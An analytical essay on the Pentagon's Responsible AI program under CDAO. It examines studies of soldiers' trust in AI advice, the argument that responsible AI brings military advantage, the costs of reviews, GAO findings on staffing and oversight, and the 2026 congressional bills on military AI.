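In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour by having 236 West Point cadets each classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds the cadets then saw advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

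The raw gap between the cadets and the civilians is weaker evidence than it looks. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjust for individual differences, but one group also took the test before ChatGPT and its rivals arrived and the other after.

The experiment's result on testing matters more for assurance. In some rounds participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in others that testing was still under way. This made a clear difference to the cadets and very little to the civilians. But the experimenters had randomized whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The cadets were responding only to the statement that it had been tested. Soldiers in the field will often have only such a statement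 to go on, since few will ever read an assurance case.

Greater understanding can reduce trust. At the 2022 workshop, Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech presented a study in which people learned more about the situation on which an AI had based its suggestions. They did better at the task and were better at noticing the AI's mistakes, but trusted it less.

A study quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support* found that trust also varies with individual predispositions, how much seems to be at stake and the information on the screen. Soldiers may also use a system they don't trust. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss senior officers who have learned to support capabilities they distrust because military leaders see AI as game-changing. Heavy use therefore doesn't prove that soldiers trust a system, let alone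 that their trust is justified.

### Does CDAO want accurate trust or just more of it?

CDAO's job includes getting AI into use, and an office with that job may care more about whether soldiers trust a system than about whether that trust is justified. A critic could point to Johnson's keynote slides, which have the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First" and where he writes that ensuring trust "catalyzes adoption". CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* requires a team to state whether it has measured users' justified confidence, whether the level is acceptable and whether it can be increased. The toolkit has no matching question about whether users trust the system too much. A team that only wanted measured confidence to rise would have counted Feigh's result as a setback.

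The reply in Johnson's material depends on the word "justified". If confidence has to match the evidence, the legitimate ways to increase it are to improve the system, gather better evidence or help users understand what they have. People who reject good advice, as DARPA's test pilots did, need to trust the system more. CDAO also has teams check that users correctly understand measures of uncertainty, and test how the system handles human error. Johnson's division has paid strangers to find faults in chatbots, which suggests it wants more than enthusiasm from users.

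The reply is convincing about the aim but less so about the incentives. A team that is behind schedule may be tempted to survey users about their trust, which takes an afternoon, rather than test whether that trust is justified, which requires a trial with known errors and may produce an unwelcome result. CDAO could reduce the temptation by having teams report how often users accept the system's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Good training should raise the first rate or lower the second. If both rise, the users may simply have become less critical.

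## Does responsible AI make a military stronger, as Johnson argues?

Johnson presents Responsible AI as a military asset. In their February 2024 slides, Johnson and Hanna quote Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying that the United States intends to win its competition with China "not in spite of our values, but because of them". They explain winning because of one's values in terms of assurance, which they say sustains the military's tactical edge.

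The idea is older than Johnson's talks. According to GAO, DoD expected in its 2022 Pathway that trust would speed up the adoption of AI by overcoming hesitancy. CDAO makes the same argument in the toolkit's executive summary. In response to the "common objection" that Responsible AI impedes warfighters, it says that Responsible AI helps them trust AI, which brings more capability to the battlefield.

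Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Responsible AI produces evidence that a system is fit for its use.
2. Warfighters and commanders who have this evidence worry less about their tools and can concentrate on the mission.
3. The department adopts AI faster because the evidence removes barriers.
4. Companies keep cooperating because they trust DoD to be a responsible steward of their technology.
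5. The American public trusts that military AI reflects its values.
6. Allies can work with American systems more easily because the tools and processes rest on shared values.
7. These effects add more military capability than the work costs in time and money.

Johnson and Hanna name the five audiences and the benefit to each. They leave the last premise unstated, although the argument fails without it.

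### Soldiers and adoption

The claim about mental load would be fairly easy to test. Two groups of analysts could use the same classifier while also answering radio calls, with only one group knowing how the classifier did in tests. If Johnson is right, the informed group should answer more calls without missing more vehicles. Johnson and Hanna cite no trial of this kind. The West Point cadets did respond to being told that their adviser had been extensively tested, but that is evidence about reliance, not mental load.

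The best evidence that Responsible AI helps adoption would be that projects using the toolkit reach the field sooner than similar projects without it. DefenseScoop referred in April 2024 to the toolkit's "early success and widespread use" but gave no figures. The 378 uses of AI that DoD had reported by February 2026 aren't evidence of this either, because nobody knows how many there would have been without Responsible AI.

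Johnson and Hanna planned versions of the toolkit for classified networks, but the Marine Corps told GAO in a survey that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report by the news site Bot Mutiny.

Even good adoption figures would not show that the military had become stronger. In the invented example, an analyst who always accepted the flawed classifier's answers found slightly fewer vehicles than one who ignored it, so adopting AI left that unit worse off.

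### Industry, the public and allies

Companies that trust DoD as a steward of their technology should be willing to show it how their products work. But Bot Mutiny reported that the Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. The companies may distrust the department, or they may be hiding their methods from competitors. In October 2026 Anthropic, a major supplier and the company behind the Claude models, asked a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to DoD's decision to label it a supply chain risk. DoD also has to trust the companies, and the argument in the slides covers only the companies' trust in DoD.

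The premise about the public is harder to connect to military strength. The most likely connection is through Congress, because voters who distrust military AI may elect people who restrict it or refuse to fund it. Several members of Congress, mainly Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI around June 2026, according to Arms Control Today. The bills suggest that the department's assurances had not satisfied their sponsors, but they don't show what the public thought or whether better assurances would have changed anyone's mind.

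The premise about allies has some concrete support. By February 2024, Johnson's team had developed a version of the toolkit for NATO and was discussing collaborations with South Korea. Johnson and Hanna describe the toolkit as a common framework in which allies could develop shared assurance cases. If a British unit wanted to use the American vehicle classifier, for example, its testers could read the American case, check whether it covered their own cameras and roads, and run only the missing tests. Without a common format, they might have to start again.

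The slides mention the NATO version in a single line, which shows only that it exists. Evidence that it helps would be an ally accepting American test results, or two countries fielding a shared system sooner because they used the same assessment. Even with a common format, two countries could read the same assurance case and disagree about what is acceptable, such as how many false alarms on civilian trucks are too many.

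### The missing data on mission success

Johnson recognised that the argument needed evidence. In February 2024 he and Hanna listed tracking Responsible AI's effect on mission success as a priority for the toolkit. Two months later he told DefenseScoop that his team hoped the autonomous weapons reviews would provide "really good data" on the requirement to be consistent with the principles and on using the toolkit to meet it.

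Johnson's keynote slides, from 17 months after that interview, contain no such results, and there are no published results to report. The team may have unpublished results, since it expected the weapons version of the toolkit to be classified.

The data would be hard to interpret in any case. Well-run projects are more likely both to use an optional toolkit and to succeed, so a simple comparison would overstate the toolkit's benefit. The weapons reviews partly avoid this problem because they are compulsory, but weapons that need a senior review differ from those that are exempt. A better design would give half of a group of volunteer projects the toolkit and support straight away and make the others wait. CDAO could then compare how the systems performed in operational tests. Johnson deserves credit for being willing to ask whether the requirement was a good one, because the answer could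 have been no.

### Does review cost too much speed?

A critic could object that reviews take time and that a rival who skips them will field its systems first. Johnson and Hanna accept part of this, acknowledging in their slides the risks of innovating too slowly and of failing to keep up with near-peer adversaries. In the keynote slides, Johnson replies that building Responsible AI in from the start avoids problems later.

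Whether a delay is worth it depends largely on how often a review finds a serious flaw. Suppose 100 vehicles a month pass the invented unit in clear weather and 100 in snow. The analyst alone finds 164 of them. An analyst who always accepts the classifier finds 162 if it is flawed and 182 if it is sound, meaning that it misses 8% in clear weather and 10% in snow. A review takes three months, including any retraining, and without it nobody notices the flaw that year. Leaving false alarms aside, the unit finds this many vehicles in 12 months:

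| The classifier at the start | Field at once | Review first | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1,944 | 2,130 | 186 more |
| Sound | 2,184 | 2,130 | 54 fewer |

On these figures, reviews are worthwhile if more than about 23% of classifiers have such a flaw (54 / (54 + 186)). The threshold rises to 45% if the review takes six months. The critic could be right about slow reviews of simple, proven software while Johnson is right about quick reviews of new systems. The calculation gives every month equal weight, which would be wrong at the start of a war.

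A review that runs alongside development may add no delay. The unit could also field the classifier immediately for clear weather and extend its use to snow later, which is better than both options in the table if the classifier is flawed. How long reviews take and how often they find serious flaws would be among the most useful figures CDAO could publish.

### What if a limit costs something?

Ethicists might have the opposite worry, that if a limit is justified because it helps the military win, that justification disappears when the limit gets in the way. Suppose the classifier often mistakes civilian trucks for military vehicles, and fixing this would take months without helping it find more military vehicles. Under the advantage argument, the only reasons to fix it are indirect, such as the anger that civilian deaths would cause, and even these are weaker if the program is secret.

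Johnson could answer that military advantage is an additional reason for responsible AI, aimed at people whom ethics alone would not persuade. The law and the ethics principles would still apply, and his team built the toolkit around them.

Some of the advantages depend on keeping limits even when doing so is difficult. An ally gains little from an American promise that holds only while it is convenient, so a country that wants this kind of trust has to treat its limits as fixed. This works only for limits that allies can observe, and only if leaders value a long-term reputation over an immediate gain.

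Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on something other than military advantage as the reason to keep the limits. An official who thinks a particular limit weakens the military could accept Johnson's whole argument and still remove that limit.

### How the wording changed

Johnson quoted the same line from Hicks in September 2025, eight months into a new administration. Other parts of the presentation had changed:

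| | February 2024 slides | September 2025 slides |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles | Listed in full | Absent from the text |
| Filters for the toolkit's questions | Include role, discipline and ethical principle | Include role and discipline |
| Name for the most essential questions | "GATE" | "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" |
| How to remove barriers to adoption | Identify and reduce risks | Identify and mitigate policy barriers |
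| Audiences | Warfighters, the department, industry, the public and allies | Warfighters, the department, other agencies, industry and allies |

The barriers in 2024 were largely doubts about the systems, which evidence could settle, but by 2025 they included the department's own policies. "GATE" and "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" both refer to the short set of essential questions, but the first name suggests a point where a project might have to stop, while the second suggests speed.

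The differences between the two presentations may not mean much. The 2025 one has six slides and the earlier one has 26, so Johnson had to leave a lot out. He was also speaking about assurance to a workshop of systems engineers. He had already presented adoption as one of the main benefits in 2024. The 2025 slogan, "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First", gives it more prominence, but under "Field First" the slide lists partnerships with allies, industry and other agencies and does not mention skipping tests.

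The later biography, from the National Cryptologic Foundation, continues the change. It calls Johnson the department's lead for "Responsible AI and AI Assurance" and connects the toolkit to the secure-by-design part of America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy. It still lists ethics among Johnson's specialties.

### What happened to the program

In August 2025 DoD placed CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to GAO. CDAO had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The move put Johnson's division one step further from the top of the department, though closer to the engineers who develop its technology.

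The Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. According to GAO, it put the department on a wartime footing, set new timelines and called for an "AI first" force. It also directed the department to measure how new AI affects missions. Those measurements could eventually provide some of the evidence Johnson wanted, but testing his argument would also require a record of which systems had gone through a Responsible AI process.

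The strategy kept the term Responsible AI but expanded its meaning. GAO reports that Responsible AI now calls for using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. These policies are rules, usually set by the vendor, on what customers may do with a model. GAO also reports that the department is to treat a model's objectivity as a primary criterion when buying.

The strategy doesn't contradict the five principles, since a project could meet them all without any such rules from its vendor. But it removes one source of restraint, so restraint depends more on the law and on DoD's own policies and reviews. It also complicates the premise about industry. In 2024 Johnson and Hanna proposed to earn companies' trust through responsible stewardship, but a company needs much more of that trust if it must give up its own limits. Johnson's known talks all predate the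 strategy, so they don't respond to it.

The department's reviews lacked staff and coordination. The division had 10 posts dating from 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and seven of the 10 were still empty in February 2026. The Responsible AI Working Council, which DoD's components had used to coordinate since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit.

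The gap modestly supports Johnson's claim about adoption. Officials from four components told GAO that they ran into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration", Bot Mutiny reported. The Air Force, for instance, had difficulty learning what other components were doing while it built its own governance structure. This suggests that coordination on Responsible AI can save effort, though GAO's examples don't show how much time anyone lost.

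Work continued outside the council, where nine of the 10 components GAO surveyed had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. But on individual projects, three of the 10 respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes.

GAO recommended that CDAO address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter, because the council could lapse again without set roles and a meeting schedule. DoD agreed to both recommendations in an email. DoD's record on related promises is poor. GAO had earlier asked for a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce. DoD partially agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025.

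### The Coons and Reed bill

Congress could give the limits a basis that doesn't depend on military advantage. On 8 June 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would make it DoD policy to maximize its use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. The senators thus share Johnson's view that wide adoption and restraint are compatible.

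The bill would turn close versions of the five principles into legal duties. The main change is to the second, which would require deliberate steps to ensure accuracy instead of steps to minimize unintended bias. Ensuring accuracy may not minimize bias, because a system can be accurate on average and still perform poorly on a rare group such as civilian trucks.

The bill would also make reviews of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a system before development, and again before fielding after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Directive 3000.09 requires three officials to approve at each stage. The bill's verification list omits consistency with the ethical principles, the condition for which Johnson's team was building its package, although the new legal duties would include much of what those principles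 require.

Some of the limits are outright prohibitions. DoD could not use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or let autonomous weapons use lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. An official could not set these limits aside by showing that they put the military at a disadvantage.

Another bill from the same day, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway as they stood on 1 January 2025. The department could not then loosen the requirement by rewriting either document.

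The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense authorization bill on 10 June, with the support of its Republican majority. The draft largely follows the Coons and Reed text. Arms Control Today reports that it also creates a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository would help test Johnson's argument, because CDAO could see whether systems that had been through the toolkit failed less often. The draft gives much of the testing to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

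The provisions then got caught up in an unrelated dispute. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense bill in July because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. By 18 September the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text, and the Senate could use its committee's draft without a floor vote, according to POGO (2026), a government watchdog group. Negotiators could still drop the AI provisions. Congress had apparently not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still calling for AI safeguards in the bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).
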